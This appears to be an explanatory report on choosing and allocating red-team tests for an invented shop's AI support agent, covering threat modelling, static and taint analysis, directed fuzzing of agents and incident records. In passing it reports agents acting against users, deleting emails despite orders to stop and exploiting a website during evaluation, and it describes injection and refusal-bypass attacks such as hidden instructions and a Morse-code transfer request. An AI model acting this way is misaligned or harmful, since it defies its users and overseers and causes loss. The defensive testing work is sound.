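Murray and colleagues show how rough the numbers can be. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss them and then estimate again. The study covered one type of ransomware attack on smaller businesses. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability to consider, each expert faced about 50 estimates per round, and the researchers say the process takes weeks or months. Experts imagine the hardest benchmark task a model can solve and then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten.

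The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, whereas the number of attackers has no such limit. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Some experts also seemed unaware that their estimates were unusual. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average should give a wide range, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline without AI and gave a figure three times lower. The exercise involved only nine volunteers and one scenario, and the experts could have agreed and still been wrong.

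Language models playing the part of experts were cheaper than human experts. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Their estimates also differed less from one another, which an evaluator could easily mistake for precision.

For the invented company, *H* is therefore probably less reliable than *q* wherever *H* depends on how many people will attack. An error in *H* affects the plan much more for some risks than for others. If *H* for risk A were five times as large, the best plan would give A about 175 tests instead of 99, and the other risks would lose little. If *H* for D were five times as large, D would get about 950 tests and B would drop from 262 to about 7. An error of a given size shifts more tests when *p* is small, because returns then diminish more slowly. The company should therefore spend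 its scarce expert time on D, whose estimates affect the plan most, even though A looks easier to discuss.

### Priorities or coverage in red teaming

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025) argues that AI red teams neglect structured threat modelling and should learn from cyber red teams, which attack an organisation's computer systems to improve its defences. A cyber red team models the goals, resources and methods of particular attackers and then imitates them. When its budget is limited, it starts with the weaknesses that real attackers are most likely to exploit.

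According to Sinha and colleagues, AI red teams often attack only the model, ignore easier ways to achieve the same goal, or try to slightly raise the success rate of an attack that nobody would bother to use. For example, if the invented company's web form let customers claim the same refund twice, a thief could do that instead of using hidden text. As evidence, Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the AI papers reported scanning a system or analysing its vulnerabilities, and none of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component.

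Papers are an imperfect guide to practice, since researchers may prefer to publish a new attack rather than the planning behind it. Some large developers now say that they do what the critics ask. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), for example, uses models of scenarios, attackers, severity and likelihood to guide red teaming. A policy document does not show how closely testers follow it, but it suggests that the critics' argument has gained some acceptance.

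Others want red teams to search more widely. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, infer from existing practice that the main aim of red teaming is to see the whole "harm surface" of a system. They argue that in-house teams fall short because their members are too alike and favour the developer's categories of harm over those that users would name. They recommend public exercises, one of which enrolled 457 US residents. Another, in Singapore, looked for bias across nine countries and languages. Their short paper gives no count of the harms that in-house teams had missed, so it is better evidence that public exercises are feasible than that they find more harms. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, go further and want red teams to question a project's assumptions before anyone builds it, including the assumption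 that it needs AI.

Both camps think that red teams look too much at the model and too little at the system around it, but they disagree about how far to trust the list of threats. The camp that favours setting priorities would move tests between the threats already in the invented company's table, while the camp that favours coverage would look for threats to add. Setting priorities works well when there is evidence about what attackers do, as there is for refund fraud, but badly for harms that nobody has yet reported, because a team will tend to rate them as unlikely or not think of them at all.

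### Harms left off the list

Gaikwad tries to measure this weakness in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (September 2026). Several recent studies found that automated red teaming beats people on standard benchmarks at lower cost. Gaikwad disputes the conclusion some readers drew, that human testers are becoming unnecessary, arguing that a benchmark fixes the list of harms in advance and that an automated attacker searches the list without identifying what is missing. Gaikwad uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the users a threat model assumes and the system's actual users.

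The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Gaikwad drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a standard English benchmark, in proportion to the sizes of its three categories. A translation model put them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and another model, Llama-Guard-3-1B, labelled each response safe or unsafe. Gaikwad then dropped the 25 copyright requests because the model could recite English lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones, so these requests tested its ability instead of its safety. That left 50 standard requests and 25 "contextual" ones, which include background text.

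| Language | Unsafe, standard (of 50) | Unsafe, contextual (of 25) | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 9.3% |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 10.7% |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 10.7% |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 9.3% |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 6.7% |

The model gave 35 unsafe responses to 375 non-English prompts and none to 75 English ones. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance in about one in 770 such experiments (p-value 0.0013). This calculation assumes the 375 prompts are independent, but they are five translations of the same 75 requests, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks.

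Gaikwad calls the result an existence proof. The samples are small, and no native speaker checked the labels, including those on the six Yoruba responses that account for that language's 24% contextual rate. A stricter check on translation quality moved the rates by at most 2.4 percentage points, but the study did not check the labelling in a similar way. The experiment covers one small model that was two years old when the paper appeared, and Gaikwad relies on earlier studies to claim that the pattern is general.

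The study shows that known harms can appear in languages that an English benchmark leaves out. It does not show that outsiders are needed to find them, because the whole test was automatic and ran on a laptop in about two hours. The human contribution was the decision to add five languages. To support the need for outsiders, Gaikwad cites other work, such as UbuntuGuard, a benchmark built from questions by 155 African experts, whose results showed that English-centred tests overstate how safe models are in other languages. Gaikwad also says it would count against the paper's argument if, for instance, an automated attacker with an English-centred list found harms specific to other cultures as often as local evaluators do.

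Risk E, the agent's failures in other languages, fits this pattern. It is easy to miss when working back from harms, because it is a condition under which A, B, C and D might all become more likely. An evaluator can guard against such omissions by checking each harm against a list of languages, channels and kinds of customer. A first check can be small. If the agent failed on 9.3% of non-English test emails, the pooled rate in Gaikwad's experiment, a sample of 30 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one failure. That experiment used harmful requests rather than customer emails, so the real rate could be quite different. If it were 1%, the chance would be only 26%.

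Outside contributors can suggest entries for both lists. Bengio and colleagues report that risk assessments are often considered more likely to identify risks when they include independent review and people from several fields and affected communities. For the invented company, the useful outsiders may be ordinary people, such as a Polish-speaking support worker or someone who used to investigate refund fraud. Jackson and colleagues found no objective test for whether a set of scenarios is sufficient, so a total over the listed ones should be read as a lower bound. A lower bound is enough for comparing the listed risks but not for making a safety case, which requires arguing that the total is acceptable.

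Revising a threat model repeatedly helps it account for changes after launch. Microsoft describes threat modelling as an "ongoing engineering mindset rather than a one-time checklist", and Van hamme and colleagues note that an attack tree makes revision easier, since an analyst can see at once which harms a new technique affects. If the invented company began to accept voicemails, which software turns into text for the agent, risk A would gain a fourth way in. With the same budget, each way in would then get about 25 tests instead of 33.

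## Static analysis: using the system's code and permissions to choose tests

An attack tree is partly guesswork about the routes to a harm, and an evaluator can check many of these guesses by reading the system without running it. For an AI agent, the evaluator examines the tools the model can call, the permissions those tools have, the data that reaches the model and the code between them. In the invented company, this would show whether the refund tool has a limit and whether the agent opens attachments. If the agent discarded attachments, the 99 tests for risk A (refunds from hidden instructions) could be split between two routes instead of three, giving each about 50 tests instead of 33.

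Reading code takes far less time than testing agents. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) describes a program that searched 67 public collections of agent code for operations that could do damage, such as running commands, changing files or contacting other computers. It found 23,866 such operations in 50.8 minutes. That is too many to test, and choosing which ones to test is harder than finding them.

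Static analysis can also add risks to the list. According to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), existing programs check for passwords left in code, excessive privileges and tools that pass on more data than needed. The paper adds a check for loops in which an agent could repeat a resource-intensive action without limit. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* reports that 16 of 20 popular agents had flaws, 36 in total, that let a request exhaust the agent's resources. The invented company's list does not include this risk.

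### Following untrusted text through the code

Taint analysis is the main method for finding paths worth testing. It treats text from outsiders as contaminated and follows it through the code:

1. Mark the untrusted inputs, such as the body of an email.
2. Mark the sensitive operations, such as a payment or a database command.
3. Trace whether a marked input can reach a sensitive operation.
4. Look for checks along the way, such as code that accepts only numbers.
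5. Rank the remaining paths for testing.

Steps 3 and 4 matter because the same operation can be dangerous in one place and harmless in another. For example, Cui describes three tools that each run a command. The first puts text from the agent straight into the command, the second replaces that text with a fixed value, and the third accepts only commands on an approved list. A search for the operation alone would flag all three. Cui's program found signs of a path from an input for 41% of the 23,866 operations, and signs of a check for 13%.

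*Agent Audit* (2026) offers a simple way to rank findings. A finding starts at 0.90 if it is in a function the model can call and 0.55 if it is in ordinary code, and a check along the path multiplies the score by 0.20. A path through a callable function therefore scores 0.90 without a check and 0.18 with one. These scores measure suspicion but not harm, so an evaluator still has to weight each path by *H*, the harm that would result from missing the flaw.

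Many paths are also near copies of one another. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026), a study of instruction files that give agents new abilities, found 1,566 paths in 11 agents and sorted them into 202 groups by the sensitive function at the end of each path. Evaluators can test one path from each group before testing a second from any group, so that near copies don't use up the budget.

Tracing is harder when data passes through a language model. Ordinary software passes a value along or changes it by fixed rules, but a model may paraphrase an email, use it to decide which tool to call, or save it for a later session. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives these as reasons why traditional taint analysis does not carry over directly. One solution is to treat all model output as untrusted. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *TaintP2X*, tracing model output to sensitive operations across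 75 code collections. Developers confirmed seven of the flaws this analysis found.

This solution is cautious, but it makes every input appear to reach every tool. If the invented agent has three inputs (email body, attachment and delivery note) and four tools (order lookup, refunds, database changes and replies), we can count 12 paths without reading the tools' code. Most of the useful information is therefore in the checks inside each tool.

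### Two paths in the invented company

Suppose the company's program copies the body of each email into the model's prompt. The model responds by calling the refund tool with an order number and an amount, and the tool sends both to the payment service. The tool's code rejects any amount above the order's price. The model's instructions say to refund each order only once, but no code enforces this.

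A single refund of double the price is therefore impossible, and tests that ask for one would be wasted. The company should rewrite them to ask for a second refund on the same order. The instruction to the model can't be relied on to prevent that, because only testing can show how often the model obeys it. The gap is realistic. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that agent developers tend to rely on instructions to the model even where a check in the code would work.

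The agent can make destructive database changes (risk D) without any attacker being involved. When a customer asks it to cancel some old unpaid orders, the model writes a condition that selects the records, and the tool inserts it into a database command. Nothing in the code limits how many records the command can change, and the settings allow the agent's account to delete from any table. Tests for risk D should therefore use requests, preferably long and muddled ones, that make the model write such conditions, since a simple question about a delivery would never reach the dangerous code. Someone also has to check the live settings, because Cui's program, for example, does not infer the permissions a system has at run time.

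This path also suggests a milder repair than removing the agent's permission to change the database. Most of risk D would disappear if the tool accepted only one order number at a time and the account could not delete records. D's expected loss is slightly larger than the harm averted by the best plan for all 1,000 tests, so this repair could avert about as much harm as the entire test budget. It would also free most of D's 621 tests for other risks.

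### Steering tests towards a flagged location

After static analysis flags a path, testers still need an input that makes the program follow it. They can search for one with a fuzzer, a program that runs other software on large numbers of automatically varied inputs and watches for failures. Ordinary fuzzers prioritise inputs that reach new code, but a directed fuzzer prioritises those that come closer to a chosen location, such as the flagged code.

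Böhme, Pham and colleagues introduced a widely used version in *Directed Greybox Fuzzing* (2017). Before the run, their tool works out how far each block of code is from the target, based on the number of steps between them in a map of the program. An input's distance is the average over the blocks it runs through. The tool rescales this distance to a number *d*, which is 0 for the closest input so far and 1 for the farthest, and gives each input a priority

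*e* = (1 − *d*)(1 − *T*) + 0.5*T*

*T* starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 during the run. At the start, every input has a priority of 0.5, so the fuzzer explores widely. By the end, *e* is close to 1 − *d*. The closest inputs then get up to 32 times as many variations as an ordinary fuzzer would give them, and the farthest get as few as 1/32 of the ordinary number. The gradual change matters because the route that looks shortest may be a dead end.

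The directed fuzzer reached its targets 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the undirected version in one set of programs and 3 to 11 times as fast in another. It exposed Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software, in under 20 minutes on average when aimed at the code change that introduced it.

Distance is a poor guide when the map of a program's calls is incomplete. *SEEDSMITH* (Zhu, Gritti and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in a web server that could be reached only through calls whose targets are set while the program runs. The map had no link to the flaw, so its distance was infinite, and a directed fuzzer failed to reach it in 24 hours. In another case, the fuzzer reached the right function but never triggered the flaw, which required an image that met six conditions at once.

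Zhu and colleagues used a language model to write better starting inputs. With these inputs, an undirected fuzzer exposed the targeted crashes better than the directed fuzzer of Böhme and colleagues. In *Directed Greybox Fuzzing via Large Language Model*, Xu, Zhao and Wang (2025) also had a model prepare the inputs and triggered 17 of 20 known flaws, while earlier directed fuzzers triggered five or six. Good starting inputs may therefore matter at least as much as steering the fuzzer toward its target.

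### Three studies of AI agents

Fuzzers for agents have to vary ordinary language, because changing random characters in an email rarely makes a model call a different tool. They usually have a language model write a prompt for the flagged path, record which tools the agent calls, and revise the prompt if the agent leaves that path. Three studies have used this approach to find flaws before attackers do.

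Liu and colleagues built AgentFuzz, which looks for sensitive operations that a user's prompt could reach. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) looks for flaws that involve several tools, for example when one tool downloads a file, another saves it and a third runs it. It links two tools if one's output fits the other's input, or if one stores something that the other can read later. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for doing so.

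| Study | Systems | Targets taken from the code | Confirmed flaws | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 20 agents | 828 sensitive operations | 34, in 14 agents | 69 hours; at most $6.90 per agent in model fees |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 agents with 998 tools | 2,388 chains of tools | 365, in 19 agents | 68 hours; 121 million tokens (units of text) |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 collections of server code | Paths to three kinds of operation | 106 | About 15 minutes per server |

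These tools report a flaw only when a test run shows it, so they raise few false alarms. All 34 flaws that AgentFuzz reported were real. LLMSmith, an earlier tool that relies mainly on static analysis, reported 10 real flaws and 332 false ones in the same agents.

Sun and colleagues come closest to a comparison with undirected testing. They used 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had judged free of them. VIPER-MCP found flaws in 120 of the vulnerable servers and raised no false alarms. A scanner that probed the servers without guidance from the code found flaws in 47 and wrongly flagged 56 of the clean ones. But the comparison favours VIPER-MCP, because 67 of the vulnerable servers were its own earlier discoveries. Its ten misses were of types it does not look for, so they were probably all among the other 63 servers. Its success rate on those 63 would then be 84%, compared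 with 92% on all 130, which is still far better than the unguided scanner's overall 36%.

Wu and colleagues tested ChainFuzzer by switching off parts of it, but did not compare it with a rival tool. Without the step that links tools into chains, it found 63 flaws instead of 365. Liu and colleagues did the same with AgentFuzz on 35 known flaws, of which the full version found 34. Choosing at random which prompt to develop further reduced this to 26, and choosing by code distance alone gave 27, so distance alone added almost nothing. Replacing the tailored starting prompts with standard ones caused the largest drop, to 19. This agrees with what Zhu and colleagues found in ordinary software.

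AgentFuzz's model fees come to about $4 per flaw, which even a shop could afford. That figure excludes staff time, including the time researchers spent preparing each agent by hand. The number of flaws found depends on what a study counts. Wu and colleagues found about 18 per agent, while Sun and colleagues found about one per 376 collections of server code. Sun and colleagues searched for only three kinds of flaw and left out tools whose purpose is to run any command they receive. Neither figure is a good estimate of *q*, the probability of a flaw, for the invented company's agent.

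### What false alarms cost

AgentFuzz tested each of its 828 targets for up to five minutes, and the whole study took 69 hours. The time needed for directed testing therefore grows with the number of flagged locations, most of which may be harmless. Cui reproduced 22 suspicious behaviours and confirmed only one as a vulnerability. Another was awaiting a decision, and existing checks made the other 20 safe.

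Suppose the invented company received a report like LLMSmith's, with 342 flagged paths of which 10 were real flaws. Suppose also that each test on a real flaw had a 2% chance of showing it, as for risk A. If the company divided its 1,000 tests equally, each path would get about three, and it could expect to find fewer than one of the ten flaws. If it knew which paths were real flaws, it could run 100 tests on each and expect to find nearly nine.

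Sorting the reports first may therefore be well worth the effort. If checking a path used as much of the budget as one test, checking all 342 would leave 658 tests, or about 66 for each real flaw, and the company could expect to find about seven of the flaws. It would find fewer if the engineer wrongly dismissed a real path, so the company should keep a few tests for paths that look safe.

### Reachable actions and likely behaviour

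A path in the code shows what an agent could do, but not how often it will do it. When Wu and colleagues wrote prompts that told the agent which steps to take and in what order, it followed the flagged chain in only 27% of runs. After their program repeatedly revised the prompts, the rate rose to 95%, although the code had not changed. Neither rate measures how often an ordinary customer's email would set off the chain.

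The model can also resist or alter a harmful request. For 14 of the 34 flaws that Liu and colleagues found, an attacker would need extra wording to get around the model's instructions or refusals. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which the model kept replacing a suspicious value with a harmless one, and their tool had to revise the prompt several times before the model passed on the original value.

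How much this resistance matters depends on the risk. A fraudster can revise an email repeatedly, as a fuzzer does, so the rate after revision is more relevant for risk A. Risk D can arise from an honest request, so the company also needs to know how the agent handles requests that nobody has tuned to cause harm. Failure rates from steered tests are biased estimates of how often the agent fails on those requests.

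A new model can change these tendencies while the paths stay the same, so after an upgrade the company could keep its map of the code but would have to repeat its tests. Changing the model may not help much against a persistent attacker. Sun and colleagues tried five models in the agent's role, with their best-performing model writing the prompts, and the number of servers with a triggered flaw varied only from 83 to 88.

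### When a scan finds nothing

A scan may come back clean only because the scanner missed the flaw. LLMSmith missed 25 of the 35 known flaws, nine because it could not trace calls that the program chose while running and 16 because its list of sensitive operations was incomplete. Calls are also hard to trace when a model chooses among tools, unless the scanner assumes that the model might call any of them.

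Text that the system stores for later is also easy to miss. AgentFuzz missed a flaw in which the agent saved text during one exchange and used it in a dangerous operation during the next. The invented company's database similarly stores delivery notes until the agent looks up the order, so a scanner that follows only the text of incoming emails would miss them.

Testing programs can also fail without any visible error. Sun and colleagues tried different models for writing and judging the test prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 triggered flaws in at most two of the 130 vulnerable servers because it refused to write the prompts. An evaluator who saw only the results might have thought the servers were safe.

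Liu and colleagues checked a random sample of 83 operations that AgentFuzz had not flagged and found one real flaw, the one involving stored text. If that sample is typical, AgentFuzz missed about ten flaws among all 794 unflagged operations, although the true number could be from one to about 50. With ten missed, it would have caught about 78% of all the flaws. It caught 97% of the flaws on the list of known ones, but it had found nearly all of those itself.

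That difference would greatly affect the invented company's plan. Suppose a scan that never raises false alarms finds nothing for risk A. If such scans catch 97% of real flaws, *q* for A should fall from 0.5 to about 0.03, and the best plan would give A no tests. If they catch 78%, *q* should fall only to about 0.18, and A should still get about 50 tests. If they catch 29%, LLMSmith's rate, *q* would be about 0.42, and A would get about 90 tests, only slightly fewer than the original 99.

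The code reveals little or nothing about some risks. For risk B (leaks of another customer's data), an engineer might notice that the lookup tool never checks whether an order belongs to the person asking, but VIPER-MCP does not cover such flaws. For risk E (failures in other languages), the code might reveal a filter that recognises only English phrases, but not how well the model understands Polish. The code reveals nothing about risk C (false statements about customers' rights), because the agent uses the same code to send false and true replies. A clean scan should therefore leave *q* for C at 0.9.

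## Using past incidents and usage records

For risks that reading the code cannot settle, such as false statements about customers' rights (C) and failures in other languages (E), an evaluator can use records of what this agent and similar systems have done. These records are an unsorted mix of news stories, complaints and engineers' notes. To set test priorities from them, the evaluator collects the reports, classifies them by cause and setting, and divides the counts by the amount of use that produced them. The evaluator then judges which cases are relevant to this deployment, revises *q* (the probability of a flaw) and *p* (the share of tests that would show it), and writes tests that repeat the relevant failures.

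### Logs, near-misses and public databases

A company's own logs match its deployment best. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, calls complaints, bug reports and similar records "incident analogues" because they serve some of the same purposes as incident records without mentioning harm. Companies have a legal reason to avoid mentioning harm, since a frank account of what went wrong can become evidence against them in court. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, suggests that in-house lawyers translate incidents into engineering requirements. An engineer might then learn that refunds need a limit without hearing about the refund that went wrong. The engineer could write a test from that requirement but couldn't use it to estimate how often the failure occurs.

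Near-misses in testing are another source of evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a METR report from May 2026 on 44 cases in which agents at four large developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. These records often include the agent's full transcript, which outsiders rarely get for a failure in ordinary use. But the number of cases depends on how many tests the developers ran and how closely they looked. Failures in tests can also harm outsiders. In late October 2026, agents that the firm Trajectory Labs was evaluating tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI.

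Public databases cover many more systems in much less detail. The AI Incident Database groups news reports by incident and numbers each one, and by mid-November 2026 the numbers had reached 1828. At that time, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,051 entries.

The OECD's total is ten times as large partly because it includes hazards, events that could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD also uses language models to classify events, and they can include events that have little to do with harm from AI. One event listed as a hazard in November was a robot start-up's failure to pay its staff after its chief executive borrowed company money to buy a home.

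### What the public databases miss

Both databases depend heavily on the news. A shop that quietly loses money on bad refunds will rarely appear in either, so the invented company should not lower *q* for risk A just because it finds few such cases. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that the monitor's entries are probably only a subset of what happens. Laws so far do little to make the record more complete. McGregor notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports only of the most serious or safety-critical cases.

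Incident counts also depend on what editors choose to search for. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them have titles about Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026), the database's lead editor, explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of fake election videos there prompted a search through past local press coverage, and warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Many of the 109 incidents in Atherton's previous roundup also came from searches for cases the database had missed, especially in languages other than English.

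Classifying incidents introduces further errors. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm scored 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Several language models matched or beat this score, but it is a low standard. An evaluator who needs *H*, the harm from missing a flaw, should therefore not copy it from a database's severity label, and will usually learn more from the account of what went wrong.

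### From counts to rates

According to Booth (2026), AI incident reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. People also used AI much more over those years, so the rise alone does not show that a typical use became riskier. *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026) divides the OECD's incident counts by the number of AI-related events in the news and finds a stable rate. This correction is crude because news coverage of AI is a poor measure of how much people use it.

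A company can learn more from its own records because it knows how many emails its agent handled. Suppose the invented company runs a pilot in which the agent answers 20,000 emails. Complaints and staff corrections yield 55 recorded failures, mostly minor ones such as a wrong delivery date.

| Kind of email | Emails | Recorded failures | Recorded per 1,000 emails | Share of failures recorded | Estimated failures per 1,000 |
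|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about orders | 16,000 | 32 | 2 | 80% | 2.5 |
| Refund requests | 3,000 | 18 | 6 | 60% | 10 |
| Changes to orders | 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 25% | 20 |

Questions account for the most recorded failures, but only because customers ask so many of them. Refunds have the most recorded failures per email. Changes to orders rank first once the company adjusts for unreported failures, since a customer may not notice a wrongly cancelled order for weeks. The company could estimate the share of failures that are recorded by rereading a random sample of emails and counting the failures that nobody had reported.

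The raw counts still matter for *H*. After the correction, questions account for about 40 failures in the pilot, refunds for 30 and order changes for 20. If each failure did the same harm, failures on questions would do the most harm in total, although a test on an order change would be eight times as likely to fail as a test on a question.

The same records could reveal risk E. Suppose 400 of the 20,000 emails were in other languages and they produced four of the 55 recorded failures. That is a rate of 10 failures per 1,000 emails, compared with 2.6 for English. With only four failures, the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 3 to 26 per 1,000, so the company has reason to run some tests in other languages but can't estimate the rate confidently. The pattern is visible only if the log includes each email's language, which a company that has never thought about E has little reason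 to record.

### The operational profile

The table's second column is a simple operational profile, a description of how often each kind of use occurs (80% questions, 15% refunds and 5% changes). A more useful profile would also divide the emails by language, length and whether they have attachments.

The profile provides the denominators for failure rates and helps the company estimate how many times a flaw would cause harm before anyone noticed. The company can also use it to fill a random reserve. A reserve of 100 emails drawn according to the profile would contain about 80 questions, 15 refund requests and five changes. If 2% of all emails were in other languages, the reserve would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them, even if nobody had listed E.

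A usage profile is a poor guide to allocating tests for rare dangers. If one email in 1,000 asks the agent to cancel a batch of old unpaid orders, 1,000 tests drawn from the profile would include about one such request, whereas the best plan aims 621 tests at risk D, destructive database changes. A pilot's profile also leaves out fraudsters who have not yet heard of the agent, and it goes out of date when customers learn what the agent can do or the shop starts a sale. The company should therefore update the profile from recent logs and base its attack tests on the threat model.

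### Which incidents matter here

Searching a public incident database for the supplier of the company's model would return many irrelevant cases and miss relevant ones. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, recommend matching on intended use instead. In the method they describe, a language model writes a short statement of the intended use of each system in the database, as if before its launch, and does the same for the company's own system. A program then ranks the incidents by how close their statements are in meaning to the company's. They warn that the generated statements may misrepresent a system and that finding no match does not show there is no risk.

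The database's additions from May to July 2026 show how much this filter removes. The largest groups were 27 cases of scams and impersonation and 25 of political influence, which are of little use for testing a refund agent. A group of only 11 cases covered agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and at least four of those are relevant:

- A support bot at Meta reportedly let people take over well-known Instagram accounts (relevant to B, leaks of another customer's data).
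- A court filing in Brazil reportedly contained hidden instructions for an AI system (A, refunds from hidden instructions).
- A user reportedly got a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens with a request in Morse code (A).
- An agent reportedly tried to delete a user's emails despite orders to stop (D).

Each of these suggests a specific test. The Morse code case, for instance, suggests checking whether a filter that catches hidden text in plain English also catches it when it is encoded.

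### Revising *q* and *p*

A report about someone else's agent is weak evidence about one's own. Suppose the company judges that it would be three times as likely to see the report about deleted emails if its own agent had flaw D as it would be otherwise. The odds of the flaw then triple, and *q* rises from 0.05 to about 0.14. Even this modest revision would raise the number of tests for D in the best plan from 621 to about 826 and cut the number for B from 262 to about 103.

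Counting the same event more than once would cause a much larger error. In May 2026, the database held about 1,470 incidents and, based on the report count in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), about four reports per incident. If the company treated four reports of one event as four independent pieces of evidence, it would triple the odds four times and raise *q* to 0.81.

Public incident reports seldom help estimate *p*, because they rarely include the number of attempts that preceded the failure. But they provide inputs that have caused a failure once, and a test built on one of these may have a higher *p* than a test invented from scratch. The company can check by running the first test a few dozen times.

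If the agent deletes a paid order in the company's own pilot, however, *q* for that flaw is 1 until someone repairs it. The company then needs to know whether the repair works and whether the same mistake can happen elsewhere.

The company can answer the first question with regression tests, which repeat the conditions of an old failure after every change to the system. For each test, it saves the email, the state of the database and the list of available tools, and defines the action that counts as a failure. It should also vary the email's wording, since an instruction added to the agent's prompt may prevent the failure only for the saved email.

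One clean run is weak evidence that a repair worked, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. If the agent failed in 10% of runs before the repair and the repair did nothing, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure again. At a failure rate of 1%, it takes 299. Ten regression tests of 29 runs each would use 290 episodes, more than a quarter of the hypothetical budget, every time the company changed its model. The company will have to drop some old tests or run them less often.

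### Where inspections avert the most injuries

Workplace-safety inspectors face the same problem as AI evaluators, on a larger scale. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners are responsible for about 8 million workplaces and visit fewer than 1% of them a year. One OSHA programme listed workplaces that had high injury rates two years earlier and chose at random which ones to inspect, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024).

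That lottery let researchers measure the effect of an inspection. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries on average over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. The researchers then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries OSHA could have averted with the same number of inspections. Inspecting the workplaces where a visit would avert the most injuries could have averted up to twice as many. Inspecting those with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. Either method could have been worth up to $850 million over the decade they studied.

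The 9% estimate of a single inspection's benefit is uncertain. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports the researchers' pre-specified analysis. Among 13,251 workplaces, those that the lottery chose had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p*-value 0.07). That analysis covered a shorter period than the 9% estimate and did not adjust for the 24% of comparison workplaces that inspectors visited anyway. The doubling is also an estimate from past data, and OSHA has not yet shown it in practice.

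*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the researchers' own summary in The Regulatory Review, identifies two weaknesses in the old approach. A bad record may be out of date, and the workplace with the most injuries may not be the one that an inspection would improve most. Both weaknesses also apply to choosing what to test, because the company may already have fixed the flaw behind an old complaint and may be unable to fix a common failure.

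Focusing on where the most injuries were expected was a good shortcut for OSHA, but an evaluator should be wary of it because the invented company's largest expected loss comes from D, where the first test is worth least.

### When inspections create the records

The injury study had records from workplaces that no inspector visited. Police often have no such records for places they don't patrol, because they discover some crimes only by being there. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn of coloured balls to model the resulting feedback loop.

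The urn contains red balls for one neighbourhood and black balls for another, in proportion to past crime records. Each day, someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends the only police officer to the neighbourhood it represents. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gets another ball of the same colour, which makes future visits there more likely. A neighbourhood gets no new balls on days when the officer does not visit, however much crime it has.

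If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the shares of red and black balls eventually settle at levels that depend on chance and the balls the urn started with, so the police never learn that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer ends up going only to the neighbourhood with the higher rate, although it has 52% of the crime. In a simulation with drug-crime data from Oakland, California, the urn model assigned every patrol to one of two areas, although that area's correct share was 56.7%.

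Crimes that residents report enter the records no matter where the officer goes, which weakens the feedback loop but does not remove it. Under the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive, the busier Oakland area gets about 60% of patrols when reported and discovered crimes are weighted equally.

Failures found in tests are like the discovered crimes, and customers' complaints are like the reported ones. Suppose the invented agent fails 2% of tests on both long and short emails, and the company runs 900 tests on long emails and 100 on short ones. It can expect 18 failures from long emails and two from short ones. If it then divides the next 1,000 tests in proportion to these failures, long emails will get 900 again, and the new results will seem to confirm the choice.

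Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding records. When the officer finds a crime, someone draws a second ball and adds a new one to the urn only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. A neighbourhood that gets 90% of visits therefore loses 90% of its records, and one that gets 10% loses 10%. In the email example, this would leave an average of 1.8 failures of each kind, correctly reflecting their equal rates.

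The rule works because the chance of adding a red ball becomes

(share of red balls) × (crime rate in the red area) × (share of black balls)

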